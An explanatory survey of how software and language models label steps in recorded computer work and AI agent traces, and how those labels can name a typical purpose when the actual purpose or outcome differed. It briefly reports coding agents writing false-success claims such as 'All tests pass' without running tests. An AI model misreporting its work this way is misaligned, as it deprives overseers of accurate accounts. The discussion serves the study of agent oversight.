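# Step labels that name a typical purpose instead of the actual one

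## What a step label claims, and how it can name the wrong purpose

A step label is a short phrase that software displays in place of a series of recorded computer events. For example, "Back up the customer file" may stand for two clicks and two keyboard shortcuts. Programs that record office work produce these labels, as do interfaces that let people follow an AI agent, meaning a language model that operates a browser, file system or code editor on someone's behalf.

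An action log is a time-ordered record of clicks, keystrokes, commands and other low-level events, often with screenshots. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this record an interaction trace in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*. A step is a group of consecutive logged events that the software presents to the reader as one unit. The step label is the phrase for that unit, and it usually names the events' purpose. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) define a step as a set of actions that accomplish "a distinguishable sub-goal". Under that definition, marking off a step requires deciding what the actions were meant to achieve.

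### Why people read labels and not logs

Logs are hard to understand on their own. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry that consists of "click(1900.8, 29.5)". Only the screenshots before and after the click show that it brought a coding application to the foreground.

Logs are also long. When Wang and colleagues recorded people doing tasks such as data analysis and design, the average recording held 5,831 raw actions. Merging successive key presses and scrolls, and turning pairs of quick clicks into double clicks, reduced this to 981, which is still more than most people would read. Coding agents log fewer actions, but still a lot to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined several thousand real sessions and found a median of 59 logged actions, but a median of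 only four claims in the agent's closing report.

Some readers are users who have handed a task to an agent and want to know whether it went right. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how these users go from making each decision to overseeing a run that can produce more than they can follow. The full record usually exists, but according to *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents after they finish, most tools that display it are for developers debugging the agent.

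The ordinary user gets a trace, which is everything the agent's interface shows about a run, including the plan, step labels, commentary and screenshots. Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a browser, lists actions under the plan step they belong to. If the user collapses the step, a summary replaces the actions. Even with those summaries, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the twelve people observed using Magentic-UI complained about material that was verbose, repetitive or not divided into meaningful units. A trace can also be wrong. In one run, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that held two.

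Analysts of recorded work also read these labels. Wang and colleagues compare how people and agents do the same job, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compare blind and sighted computer users, and Jiang and colleagues want organisations to be able to audit how their tasks get done. An analyst who counts labels across hundreds of sessions will rarely check them against the recorded clicks, so errors in the labels carry over into the counts.

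### Three claims in one phrase

A reader can take three claims from "Back up the customer file": somebody copied the file, they did it to have a spare in case the original is lost, and the spare now exists. These claims are hard to separate because "back up" names an act, its aim and its result at once.

MAP, a framework by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, partly separates what an action did from its purpose. It has separate levels for the input, what the input did and changed in the interface, the method, and the goal. The researchers write that the level for changes records what occurred "but not why it contributed to the user's task", and it includes a code for an action that had no effect. The separation is weaker at the method level, where corrections and retries do not start a new segment and recovery actions take the label of the procedure they support.

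Jiang and colleagues combine aim and result more openly. They instruct a language model to name "the intended local outcome" of a group of actions, and to group failed attempts with the operation the person was trying to complete. This is a sensible way to group events, but it means a group containing only failed attempts can get a name that describes a success.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted 20,641 claims from the closing reports of coding agents, which are longer than step labels but raise the same problem. Of these claims, 62.7% were about actions the agent had taken, 32.0% were about outcomes, and 5.3% were about things the agent had left undone. A reader can check an action claim against the log, but outcome claims are harder to check. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run a test. This is a false-success report,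 an agent's statement that an action worked when it failed or its result was unknown.

Claims about purpose are even harder to check, and the sorting scheme has no category for them. A log records the paste and may include a screenshot of its result, but it doesn't record the reason for the paste. A reader has to infer the reason from the surrounding events or from what someone wrote before or after the paste.

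### One log, three sets of facts

Suppose the log contains a click that selects a customer spreadsheet, the shortcut for copy, a double click that opens another folder, and the shortcut for paste. The label is "Back up the customer file". Suppose also that people in this office who copy the spreadsheet to another folder are nearly always backing it up. Backing up the file is then the typical purpose, which is what people usually want to achieve with a sequence of this kind. The actual purpose is what the person was trying to achieve with this particular sequence, whether or not they succeeded. The outcome is what the step changed on the computer.

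The input events stay the same in each of the following cases.

| Case | What the operator did | What it was for | That it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only: the system refuses the paste because the folder is read-only | Partly false: the operator pressed the keys, but no copy reached the folder | True | False |
| Duplicate: an identical backup already existed elsewhere | True | True, if the operator did not know about the other backup | True but misleading: the file was already safe |
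| Draft: the copy is a draft for someone to edit | True | False | Misleading: a copy exists, but it will not stay as it is |

The read-only case is the dangerous one in the short run, because a reader who trusts the label may overwrite the original. The label still names the right purpose, since the operator wanted a backup but failed to get one. If an agent wrote the label about its own work, the agent has also falsely reported success.

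In the duplicate case, the label misleads by suggesting that the step made a difference. It is hard to point to a false word in the label, because a backup does exist after the step, but one also existed before it. An analyst who adds up the time spent on useful work will count the step as useful. If the operator knew about the other backup, the label may also be wrong about the purpose, and the reader has to look for another reason for the copy.

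Recorded sessions contain cases close to this one. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) asked people to infer a phone user's goal from a recording. When the task was "Turn WiFi on" and the WiFi was already on, they inferred something more like "Show WiFi settings". In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) mention the task "Delete all emails from sender X" on a phone with no emails from that sender, where nothing in the recording could reveal that deletion was the goal. Both examples concern descriptions of a whole short session rather than a single step, and the people in the WiFi example cautiously chose a vaguer purpose than the real one.

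In the draft case, every visible fact fits the label, because the copy exists and its contents match the original. But the original is now the version worth protecting, and a colleague who later restores "the backup" will overwrite good figures with half-edited ones.

The evidence is in a different place in each case. A screenshot taken just after the paste would probably show the refusal. Evidence of the duplicate is in a folder that nobody opened during the session. Evidence of the draft appears later, when someone starts editing the copy, or is in an instruction outside the log. Whoever writes the label may also have less information than the log contains. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues withhold screenshots, task descriptions and task outcomes from their labelling model so that one procedure can run on recordings from different sources.

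### The mark of a typical-purpose label

A typical-purpose label states a step's typical purpose when the actual purpose or the outcome was different. The label would have been the same if the facts had been different. Detecting this requires a minimal pair, which is two cases that differ only in one fact a correct description should reflect, such as a folder that accepts the paste and one that refuses it. If both cases are labeled "Back up the customer file", a reader cannot tell from the label whether a backup exists.

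The same label can correctly describe steps with different purposes. "Copy the customer file to another folder" fits whether the copy is a real backup or a draft, because the label makes no claim about purpose. A label is a problem when it states a purpose and would have stated the same one whatever the actual purpose was.

Common checks on labels do not test whether a label names the actual purpose. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the actions in each step were consistent with its stated goal, and it judged 92.8% of human steps and 95.6% of agent steps consistent. But copying and pasting is consistent with making a backup in the duplicate and draft cases. It is also consistent in the read-only case unless the judge sees the refusal, which it could miss because it received a screenshot only every ten actions. A high score on this check rules out goals that the actions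 could not have served, but labels that name a typical purpose instead of the actual one can still pass.

Agreement between readers is no better a safeguard. Berkovitch and colleagues had two people separately describe the tasks in Android recordings. Their descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the real task only 76% of the time, mostly because the real task was more specific. On websites, descriptions matched the real task 80% of the time. The study also assumes that every recorded session achieved its goal and treats the most likely intent as the correct answer, so its test does not cover a refused paste. The preference for the most likely intent matters a good deal once language models write the labels.

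Two other errors look similar. A wrong boundary puts events into the wrong step, for instance by separating the copy from the paste. An invented detail is something in the label that never happened, such as the user selecting an item. Cohen and colleagues found invented details in 4 of 20 descriptions they checked by hand. "Back up the customer file" can be wrong without either error, because the file and the folder are both in the log and the step can begin and end in the right place.

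Counts of labelling errors can therefore understate how often labels name the wrong purpose. Among 136 method-level errors that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues inspected, 93.4% concerned how the software had grouped the actions, and only 6.6% were a wrong label on a correctly bounded step. But their labels come from a fixed list of 13 methods, which is too coarse to reveal this kind of error. For example, "export" means saving a separate copy of something to a destination, so it would presumably be a correct label for both a backup and a draft. Their reference example applies this definition a little loosely. It labels copying a video to the clipboard as "export", although the video reaches no destination until a later step pastes it into a presentation.

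### Whose purpose

"Actual purpose" can mean the purpose of the agent, its user or the software feature. Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare the customer file for a mailing, and the agent copies the file before editing the original. The user wants a mailing list, while the agent, going by its plan, wants something to fall back on. The copy command is simply for duplicating things. If it were called "Create backup", its name would include a purpose, but people would still use it for other ends, perhaps to carry a file to another computer. The label "Back up the customer file" correctly describes the agent's purpose here, but not the user's.

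Several descriptions of one act can be true at once. Someone who presses two keys may also be duplicating a file and preparing for a mailing. Only some of these descriptions explain why they did it, and the explanation depends on whom you ask.

These purposes are hard to infer from a record. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person who chose a flight for its price would make the same clicks as one who chose it for its departure time. When they asked a model to include the user's intent in its summary of each action, it speculated so much that they put the guesses in a separate field, "speculative intent", and discarded that field before the next stage. An agent's written plan is some evidence of what a step was for, but it isn't conclusive, because agents don't always follow their plans. The coding agents that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps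 they had planned.

Unless qualified, "actual purpose" means the purpose of the person or agent that carried out the events. For an agent, this is the sub-goal it was acting on at that point in the run, as far as the plan, commentary and neighbouring events show it.

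## Labels from templates and fixed sentence forms

The simplest way to produce the label "Back up the customer file" is to store the phrase in advance. A template labeller is a program with a list of rules that each pair a pattern of events with a phrase. When a pattern matches the log, the program prints the phrase, usually after filling a gap with a name from the log, such as the file's name.

Software has long used templates to write step labels. Oracle's User Productivity Kit, which records software tutorials, writes an instruction for each thing the tutorial's author does on screen. According to Oracle, the program selects stored text based on the key or mouse action and the type of object the author clicked. A reference chapter from Packt prints the full list of about a hundred entries, most of them as plain as "Click the [name] button". A few refer to what the user wants without specifying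 it, as in "Click the desired date". Only the entry for a dropdown button states a clear purpose, ending with "to activate the menu". People nearly always click such a button for that reason, but the text would be the same if the menu failed to open.

Windows had a plainer recorder, Steps Recorder, for people reporting faults to technical support. Microsoft shows its entries in the form "user left-click on Text", which doesn't give the purpose of the click. The tool didn't record typed text, so users had to add anything important in a comment. Microsoft's *Steps Recorder deprecation* announces the end of the tool, which has shown users a warning banner since a Windows 11 update in February 2024.

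### The spreadsheet example in a three-rule template

A template for office work needs phrases that cover more than one click. Here is a small invented one.

| Events the rule looks for | Stored phrase | What the phrase assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Select a file, copy, open another folder, paste | "Back up the [file]" | The copy arrived, and it is meant as a spare |
| Select a file, cut, open another folder, paste | "Archive the [file]" | The file arrived, and work on it has finished |
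| Select a file, press Delete | "Clear out the old [file]" | The file is gone, and it was out of date |

The log from the earlier example fits the first rule. The program puts "customer file" in the gap and prints "Back up the customer file".

If the folder is read-only, the operator still presses the same keys, so the rule still matches and produces the same label. Whoever wrote the rule, possibly years before this session, was thinking of the usual case, in which pasting works and people copy this spreadsheet to keep it safe. The label depends only on the events that the rule checks, so sessions in which those events match get the same label, whatever else differs. The refused paste, the duplicate backup and the draft all get the label "Back up the customer file", just as a real backup does.

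The author could add a condition that the file must appear in the destination folder. The refused paste would then no longer count as a backup, but the copied draft still would, because it does arrive there.

Conditions in a labelling rule can distinguish purposes when the log records the difference and the rule's author knew to look for it. In *From Low-Level Events to Activities*, Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues labelled events from a digital whiteboard on a Norwegian hospital ward. A nurse's visit to a patient produces the same two call-button events whether it is routine or a response to an alarm. The rule for "Shift" therefore requires a change of responsible nurse in the previous 30 minutes, and the rule for "Alarm" requires a call from the patient in the previous 10 minutes.

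The researchers drew up 18 such patterns from observation and staff interviews, and these accounted for 91% of the recorded behaviour. That figure measures how well the patterns fit the events, not how often the labels named the right activity.

*Guided Process Discovery* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2018) presents a later version of the method and describes a pattern as the events "expected to be seen" for an activity, together with the activity's name. Real logs have gaps, so the program looks for the closest fit and tolerates missing events. In an example from the first paper, a patient raises an alarm and a nurse arrives, but the log has no button press for the nurse leaving. The program adds the missing press and lists the alarm as started and completed. This repair is right if the button failed to register, but the output would look the same if the nurse never completed the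 visit.

### Labels written in code before the step runs

Programmers attach some labels directly to steps, so no matching is needed. Temporal is a platform that runs long programs, including AI agents, and records every step so that a run can survive a crash. Programmers often send all of an agent's model calls through one reusable function, so those steps all have the same name in the record. Hei (2026), in *Label your agent steps*, recommends using a summary field to tell them apart.

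Hei's example is a coding agent that plans a change, edits a file, runs the tests, asks a model to judge the result, and then waits before checking again. The code that starts the planning step includes the text "Plan changes". Temporal's *Enriching the User Interface* describes the label field as a string of up to 200 bytes, which the program attaches when it starts the step, before there is a result to describe. If the model returns a useless plan, the label will still be "Plan changes".

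This does little harm when the label names an activity and the display shows separately whether the step failed. Hei presents this as a benefit, since an operator can see which step a run had reached when it failed. The label "Wait for CI" is riskier. CI is continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of changed code, but the step only waits five seconds, whether or not the tests have finished. Someone skimming the record could easily conclude that the tests had finished.

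A program can also choose a label's text during the run. When the tests keep failing and the agent starts to look for the cause, Hei suggests labels such as "restart test runner". A label like this can reflect earlier failures, but the program writes it before anyone knows whether the restart worked.

Temporal has a field for the whole run, called current details, which the program can rewrite repeatedly. According to Hei, the field is visible only during the run, and Temporal does not save it in the event history. Someone who reviews the run afterwards sees the summaries written in advance and has to compare them with the recorded results.

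### Fixed lists of categories

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues leave the matching to a language model but keep the phrases fixed. At the method level, the model picks from the list of 13 labels or answers "unknown". Its instructions define a method as the subgoal an action contributes to, "not what the individual action immediately does". Opening a font menu, choosing a size and confirming the choice are therefore all labelled "format".

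This makes sense because the researchers want to compare people who work in very different ways. A blind user, for example, may press Tab six times to reach a button that a sighted user clicks. If each label described only the action's immediate effect, the two users would seem to be doing different things.

These labels can hide failures. Because recovery actions inherit their procedure's label, a refused paste, the click that closes the error message and a second refused paste would probably all be labeled "export", although no copy reached the folder. At the level below, which records effects, the model marked 4.3% of sighted users' actions and 21.1% of blind users' actions as having no effect. Many of these were harmless screen-reader commands for exploring a page, but at the method level they are given a purpose like any other action. An analyst therefore needs both levels to check what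 happened.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the system's labels with manual ones on 30 recordings containing 2,342 actions. Agreement averaged 79.5% for methods and 87.3% for immediate effects. For methods, it ranged from 63.4% on a set of synthetic agent recordings to 93.0% on recordings of another agent. The researchers reported labels assigned by fixed rules as 100% correct "by construction", meaning nobody checked them by hand.

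These figures concern real step labels, but they don't measure how often a label named a typical purpose instead of the actual one. The people labelling by hand followed the same scheme as the model, so if both called a failed attempt "export", that counted as agreement. The researchers describe the results as a measure of how consistently the system follows their scheme.

The researchers also found that misidentifying an action, which includes naming the wrong button, made almost no difference to whether its method label was right. Labels at the method level were wrong for 36.2% of the actions that the model had misidentified at the level below, and for 37.3% of those it had identified correctly. These rates are higher than the average above because they count every action equally and the system did worst on the longest recordings. The researchers conclude that the surrounding sequence mostly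 determines the method. That makes the labels robust to small mistakes, but it also suggests that one failed action would do little to change them.

The model was told to choose the closest match from each fixed list, so an action with an unusual purpose will tend to get the label of a common one. Across the main dataset, 99.2% of the fields with a fixed list received a defined label rather than "unknown". The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that their lists cover what people do, but the figure may also reflect the instruction to choose the closest match. They name errors, recovery and task success as things to add.

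### Sentences with a compulsory purpose

A fixed sentence form lets the model choose the words but sets what kind of information the sentence contains. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a system for phone assistants that infer what a user is doing and suggest what to do next. A model receives a single action, with screenshots from before and after it and a red marker where the user tapped. It must describe the action in at most 20 words, in the form "[On/In] [PackageName], [Action Details], to [Purpose]".

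The form requires a purpose but has no place for the result. The model also has to give a purpose for each tap separately, even if the reason for a tap only becomes clear several taps later. In the read-only case, the second screenshot might show the refusal, and a careful model could mention it in the action details. But it would still have to end the sentence with a purpose, and the obvious one is "to back up the customer file". For the draft, the screenshots would give the model no reason to write anything but the typical purpose.

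A second model then uses these sentences, without the screenshots, to group the actions and name the user's intention. A guess about one tap thus becomes evidence about the whole sequence. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, removed their model's guesses about intent before the next stage.

Yan and colleagues tested their system against unusually good evidence of actual purposes. Ninety phone users recorded their normal activity, and whenever they switched apps, a dialog box asked what they intended to do. The researchers scored the system's output by semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meanings and gives 1 for a perfect match. Three models' descriptions of single actions scored between 0.54 and 0.64 against reference descriptions. The best models' labels for whole intentions scored only about 0.5 against the users' statements, even when the models had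 grouped every action correctly.

The researchers took 100 correctly grouped sequences and sorted the lowest-scoring quarter by type of error. Most of these labels were too general or left out details, and fewer were false, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half the labels were wrong. Typical-purpose labels have the opposite fault, because "Back up the customer file" is specific and may be untrue. Such a label could share enough words and meaning with the right answer to stay out of the lowest quarter. The study did not score the purpose part of the sentence separately, so its results don't show how often the required purpose slot produced a wrong purpose.

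The training data may also bias labels towards success. About four-fifths of the benchmark consists of generated sequences, in which an agent carried out an invented intention on a simulated phone. The researchers used a model to check whether the agent had achieved the intention in each sequence, and removed the 8,848 of 68,210 sequences that failed. This filtering makes sense for teaching an assistant to complete tasks, but it leaves few generated examples of failed attempts for training a labeller.

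The name of a field may affect what a model writes in it. In ConnectOnion's *An Action Is Not a Reason*, the developers of an agent toolkit asked an agent whether a machine was ready for release. The agent ran a command that prints details of the operating system, and filled a field called "reason" with a long sentence saying that it needed to inspect the system "because the user asked me to verify release readiness". The developers then renamed the field "summary" and described it as a short action phrase. When they replayed the same check, the label was "Check the operating system".

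This is one developer's observation of one task. The field's description changed along with its name, so either change could have made the difference. The motive in the first version may well have been true, but ConnectOnion objects that the interface presented a generated account of motivation as an observed fact. The claim in the new label is smaller, and a reader can check it by opening the command and its output.

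### The case for templates

Templates are easier to check than sentences a model writes freely, because all their phrases are written before anyone uses them. Someone could read the hundred or so entries in Packt's list in an afternoon, find the one about activating the menu, and decide whether to cut its ending. The last column of the three-rule table comes from the same exercise and lists in advance the ways each label can be wrong.

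Templates also make regular mistakes, so an analyst who discovers that people in one office copy the spreadsheet to make drafts can search for every "Back up" label from that office and check those sessions. Correcting the rule then corrects the label everywhere, provided the logs still exist. Templates also take almost no compute to run. ConnectOnion's interface still uses them to derive a label from the tool's name for old recordings that have no summary.

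Good rules take a lot of effort to write, however, as the interviews at the Norwegian hospital suggest, and somebody has to revise them when the work changes. The safest phrases are also the least informative. "Click the Save button" is hard to get wrong, but a reader will learn little from a hundred such lines about what the clicks were for. Adding a purpose to a template makes it more useful, but also adds an assumption that someone has to check.

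A sentence form like the one in *Act2Intention* guarantees that every sentence will give a purpose, but the specific purpose isn't known until the model has written the sentence. There is no list of phrases to check, so a reviewer has to look for mistakes one sentence at a time.

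## How language models infer a purpose from a series of actions

A language model that has to end its sentence with a purpose will not find one in the log. It has to guess, going by the events themselves and by what people who produce such events usually want. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence comes in, gives the right weight to each:

P(purpose | actions) ∝ P(actions | purpose) × P(purpose)

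The last term is the prior, the probability of the purpose before anyone looks at this log. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of these events if the person had that purpose. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every candidate purpose, then scaling the products so that they add up to 1, gives the probability of each purpose, called its posterior.

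Bayes' rule serves here as a standard for a language model's answers, which may fall short of it. Using the rule this way doesn't assume that the model keeps a table of priors in its weights. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes one way to check a model against the rule. The experimenters give a language model the prior for each hypothesis about what an agent prefers and the probability of each action under each hypothesis, then compare its conclusions with those of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. A model that labels steps isn't given these probabilities, so any similar weighing it does is hidden.

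### The spreadsheet example in numbers

Suppose that in the office from the earlier example, nine out of ten copies of the customer spreadsheet are backups and the tenth is a draft for someone to edit. The priors are then 0.9 for a backup and 0.1 for a draft. In both cases, the person selects the file, copies it, opens another folder and pastes. If both purposes make the logged events equally likely, the likelihoods cancel and the probability of a backup stays at 0.9, the same as it was before anyone read the log.

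Later in the log, someone edits the copy. People rarely edit a backup but usually edit a draft, so the edit has a likelihood of 0.02 if the copy was made as a backup and 0.7 if it was made as a draft.

| Purpose | Probability before the edit | Likelihood of the edit | Product | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | about 0.20 |
| Draft | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.070 | about 0.80 |

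The edit is 35 times as likely for a draft as for a backup, which is more than enough to outweigh the nine-to-one odds in favor of a backup. Weaker evidence would change the probabilities but not the label. If the operator had pasted the file into a folder called "For Anna", and that were five times as likely for a draft, the probability of a draft would rise only to about 0.36, and the best guess would still be "Back up the customer file".

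The absence of an edit is also evidence. If the log covers the whole period in which an edit would have come and shows none, the probability of backup rises to about 0.97. A labeller that writes its phrase as soon as the paste is over can use neither an edit nor its absence. When the program built by Jiang and colleagues describes a single event, it deliberately uses the next screenshot only to see what changed, not to infer an intention. This is a sensible guard against hindsight, but an edit can then count only later, when the program groups events by objective.

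A labeller's average accuracy on ordinary work can be high even if it never recognises a draft. Out of 1,000 copies in this office, 900 are backups and 100 are drafts, so a labeller that always writes "Back up the customer file" is 90% accurate but gets every draft wrong. A labeller that writes "draft" when it finds a later edit gets 882 backups and 70 drafts right. Its accuracy is 95.2%, only 5.2 percentage points higher, although it recognises 70% of the drafts instead of none.

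Always writing the same label is reasonable when the log stops at the paste, because any other label would be wrong more often than "back up". But the label states a purpose with a probability of 0.9 as fact, so the reader can't distinguish it from a label backed by good evidence.

The prior of 0.9 is also specific to this office. A language model's expectations about why people copy files come from its training data and perhaps its prompt, and they may have little to do with how a particular team works. In an office where half the copies are drafts, a labeller that still assumes a prior of 0.9 will be wrong half the time, even though the logs look exactly the same.

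The paste is about as likely to be refused whether the operator wanted a backup or a draft, so the refusal leaves the probability of the inferred purpose at 0.9. That estimate is correct, but the label "back up" also implies an outcome, which the calculation doesn't cover. For the duplicate backup, the inference depends on whether the operator knew that an identical backup existed, because someone who knew would have little reason to make another.

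*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a version of the rule that can take such knowledge into account. This method, called Bayesian inverse planning, infers a person's goal and beliefs together. To compare two candidate goals, it adds up the logarithms of how much more likely each action is under one goal than under the other, and includes a term for how the person's beliefs changed. A language model can supply the likelihoods. In practice, the method picks the candidate with the highest accumulated likelihood, regardless of how common each goal is. The four spreadsheet events would then produce a tie between backup and draft, which arguably reflects the evidence better than the label "Back up the customer file".

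### What people can recover from a recording

The human benchmark comes from Berkovitch and colleagues, whose readers matched the real task in 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions. The readers were two language-processing specialists who didn't know the data. Each was asked to write the most likely goal for 50 sessions of each kind. A description matched the real task if every reasonable way of carrying out either one would also carry out the other.

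One of the misses is a smaller version of the spreadsheet problem. The task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels, and the user picked the only listed truck that had them, which was also the cheapest. Both specialists wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck. Their guess was reasonable, since many people want a cheap truck and nothing the user did pointed to the wheels, but it named a typical purpose instead of the actual one. The researchers found this pattern on websites. When no action supported an unlikely constraint, people wrote down the most natural one or left the constraint out. Because readers share a prior, they make the same mistakes, which is how two of them can agree with each other more often than either is right, as they did on the phone recordings.

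The researchers gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same job and had people judge 100 descriptions from each model for each kind of recording. The judges decided whether the recording fulfilled the description and, separately, whether the description matched the real task.

| Model and recordings | Recording fulfils the description | Description matches the real task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, web | 86% | 44% |
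| Gemini 1.5 Pro, web | 87% | 58% |
| GPT-4, phone | 78% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, phone | 88% | 57% |

The gap between the columns consists of descriptions that fit what happened but don't state what the user set out to do. Many of these were too general or too specific rather than simply false. GPT-4's web descriptions, for instance, were a partial match in another 42% of cases. Anyone who checked these descriptions only against the recordings would have thought the models much better at finding purposes than they were.

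Some descriptions were too specific because the models had seen how the session ended. If a user looks for recent news about Apple stock and clicks on an article, a model may write that the user wanted to read that particular article, even though the user could hardly have known beforehand that it existed. Such a description presents the outcome as the purpose, and it will always fit the recording because it was based on the recording.

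*AgentHER* (2026) does this deliberately, to turn failed agent runs into training examples. A language model receives a summary of what the agent achieved and writes a new user request that would make the run a "PERFECT, SUCCESSFUL execution", without referring to the request that the agent failed to fulfil. Another model, told to be strict, accepts the new request only if the log clearly supports every claim in it. This makes sense for training, since the run is an example of how to fulfil the new request. But a labeller that worked this way would produce labels that pass a strict check against the log while hiding that the agent had been trying to do something else.

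### Purposes that leave no evidence

In the truck example, a different user might have left a clue, perhaps by filtering the list by wheel size. But sometimes users with different purposes would take the same actions, so there is no clue. Cohen and colleagues describe a case where the task was "Delete all emails from sender X" and no such emails existed. The user would presumably look for them, find none and stop, as would a user who only wanted to know whether X had written.

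The two purposes make the recorded events equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the posterior equals the prior. Neither a more capable model nor a person who spent an hour on the log could tell from it which purpose was the real one.

Phone recordings contain other cases like the earlier example, where the WiFi was already on. Berkovitch and colleagues mention tasks with the instruction to open an app and install it if necessary. When the app was already installed, the recording contained no evidence of the second half of the instruction, and models predicted only "open".

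Cohen and colleagues suggest treating the human figures of 80% and 76% as a practical upper bound. They describe these figures as rates at which people agreed with each other, but in the original results they are the rates at which people's answers matched the true goal. The agreement rates were 81% and 94%. The bound also applies only to someone who has just the recording. A colleague who knows why this team copies files has a better prior, and someone who can ask the user, as the smartphone maker that supplied Yan and colleagues with data did, doesn't need to infer the purpose at all. When an AI agent does the work, there is usually a written instruction, but it gives the user's purpose for the whole task, not the agent's purpose for each step.

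### How training teaches a model to embellish

A model can also learn to state purposes that its input doesn't support. Cohen and colleagues found this while trying to get good descriptions of intent from models small enough to run on a phone, so that recordings of people's screens could stay off company servers. Small models did badly when they had to read a whole session at once, so the researchers split the task into two stages.

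In the summary stage, a model describes each interaction separately. It receives the previous, current and next screens, and lists the important details on the current screen and what the user did. It puts its guesses about the user's aim in a "speculative intent" field, which the program deletes before continuing. Asking only for concise summaries hadn't worked, because the model left out crucial details.

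In the second stage, another model reads the summaries of the whole session and writes one description of what the user wanted. The researchers fine-tuned this model (trained it further) on examples that paired a set of summaries with the task the user had actually been given. The tasks often contained details that the summaries lacked. Cohen and colleagues explain that training on such pairs inadvertently teaches a model to fill in missing details with no basis in the input. To prevent this, the researchers first had a large language model delete every detail from the training answers that didn't appear in the matching summaries.

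To score the results, the researchers used a language model to break each description into small facts. "A flight from London to Kigali", for example, contains two facts. Precision is the share of facts in the model's description that are also in the true one, and recall is the share of the true facts that the model's description includes. F1 combines precision and recall. The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on website sessions.

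| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.814 | 0.746 | 0.752 |
| Summaries written without the neighbouring screens | 0.794 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| Free-form summaries, with no separate field for guesses | 0.791 | 0.737 | 0.731 |
| No fine-tuning in the second stage | 0.719 | 0.802 | 0.724 |
| Training answers not cleaned | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.738 |

Removing the separate field for guesses hurt the results only slightly. The last row, which shows the results without the cleaning, is more relevant here. Precision falls from 0.814 to 0.756, as expected of a model that makes things up, but recall rises from 0.746 to 0.773, so some of the embellishments must have been true. Bayes' rule explains why. The model has to fill in a detail missing from the input based on what users in such sessions usually want, and that guess will often be right. A developer who cared mostly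 about recall would therefore have a reason to skip the cleaning.

Even with cleaned training answers, the second stage of the full method still invented 8% of the facts in the final descriptions. Of the remaining facts, 20% were in the summaries but not in the true description, so wrong or irrelevant material from the summary stage was a bigger problem than invention in the second stage. The summaries also left out 16% of the true facts, and the second stage dropped 18% of the rest.

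These are good measurements of whether descriptions are accurate and complete, but they show little about whether the stated purpose is correct. The scoring counts all facts equally. If the true description were "copy the customer file to the shared folder as a draft" and the model wrote "as a backup", it would presumably get most of the facts right and lose only a little for getting the purpose wrong. The researchers also count a description as comprehensive when it gives all the information about the intent that someone would need to re-enact the session, but that person would press the same keys whether the copy was a backup or a draft.

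Unrecoverable purposes also affect the scores. On Android sessions, the full method's F1 was only 0.596 against the tasks in the dataset, but 0.701 against descriptions that experts had written for 100 of the recordings. The researchers conclude that many details in the original tasks had not been carried out in the recordings, or could not have been. That is probably right, but using expert descriptions also changes what the score measures. An expert who sees a fruitless search for emails won't write that the user wanted to delete them, so a system that misses this purpose is no longer marked down for it.

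### Results from newer models

Berkovitch et al. and Cohen et al. tested Gemini 1.5 models from 2024, alongside GPT-4 and Qwen2. The later studies described below used newer models, but none repeated the same test.

Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *FC-MIR*, had four experts grade a commercial model's summaries of 30 phone recordings. The summaries scored 0.96 out of 1 for getting the actions in the right order and 0.90 for the reasonableness of the intent, the lowest of five measures. Of the marks for intent, order and format, the experts disagreed most on intent, with totals ranging from 49 to 57 out of 60. An automatic judge gave intent 57, the same as the most generous expert, although it marked missing actions much more harshly than any of the experts did. A reasonable intent isn't necessarily the real one, as "Book the cheapest truck" shows.

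*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of real purposes. The researchers recorded 120 sessions of 54 novices working in programs such as Photoshop and Excel, and asked them to say aloud what they were doing and thinking. A model listed intentions based on this narration and wrote three plausible wrong answers for each, and the researchers checked them. The models being tested saw 32 frames from each clip, without sound, and had to choose among the four answers. The clips lasted 25 seconds on average.

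Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 71.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. It scored 65.4% on a stricter measure, which requires the model to prefer the right answer to each wrong one in separate comparisons. So a model released in late 2025 still often chose a purpose that looked plausible on screen but wasn't the user's. These scores aren't comparable with the 80% that people achieved on websites, because choosing from a list is easier than writing a description, while novices' work in Photoshop is probably harder to follow than a short web task.

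The researchers also asked the models to sort clips from the same recordings into nine states, such as exploring options, performing actions confidently, being frustrated and debugging. The models recognised frustration in only 7% of the clips that showed it and debugging in only 4%. They classified 39% of the frustrated clips and 43% of the debugging clips as confident action, and most of the others as exploration, mistaking repeated clicking for progress. This test covered the user's state, not the wording of labels, but a labeller that mistakes struggling for steady work can easily name a step after its usual goal.

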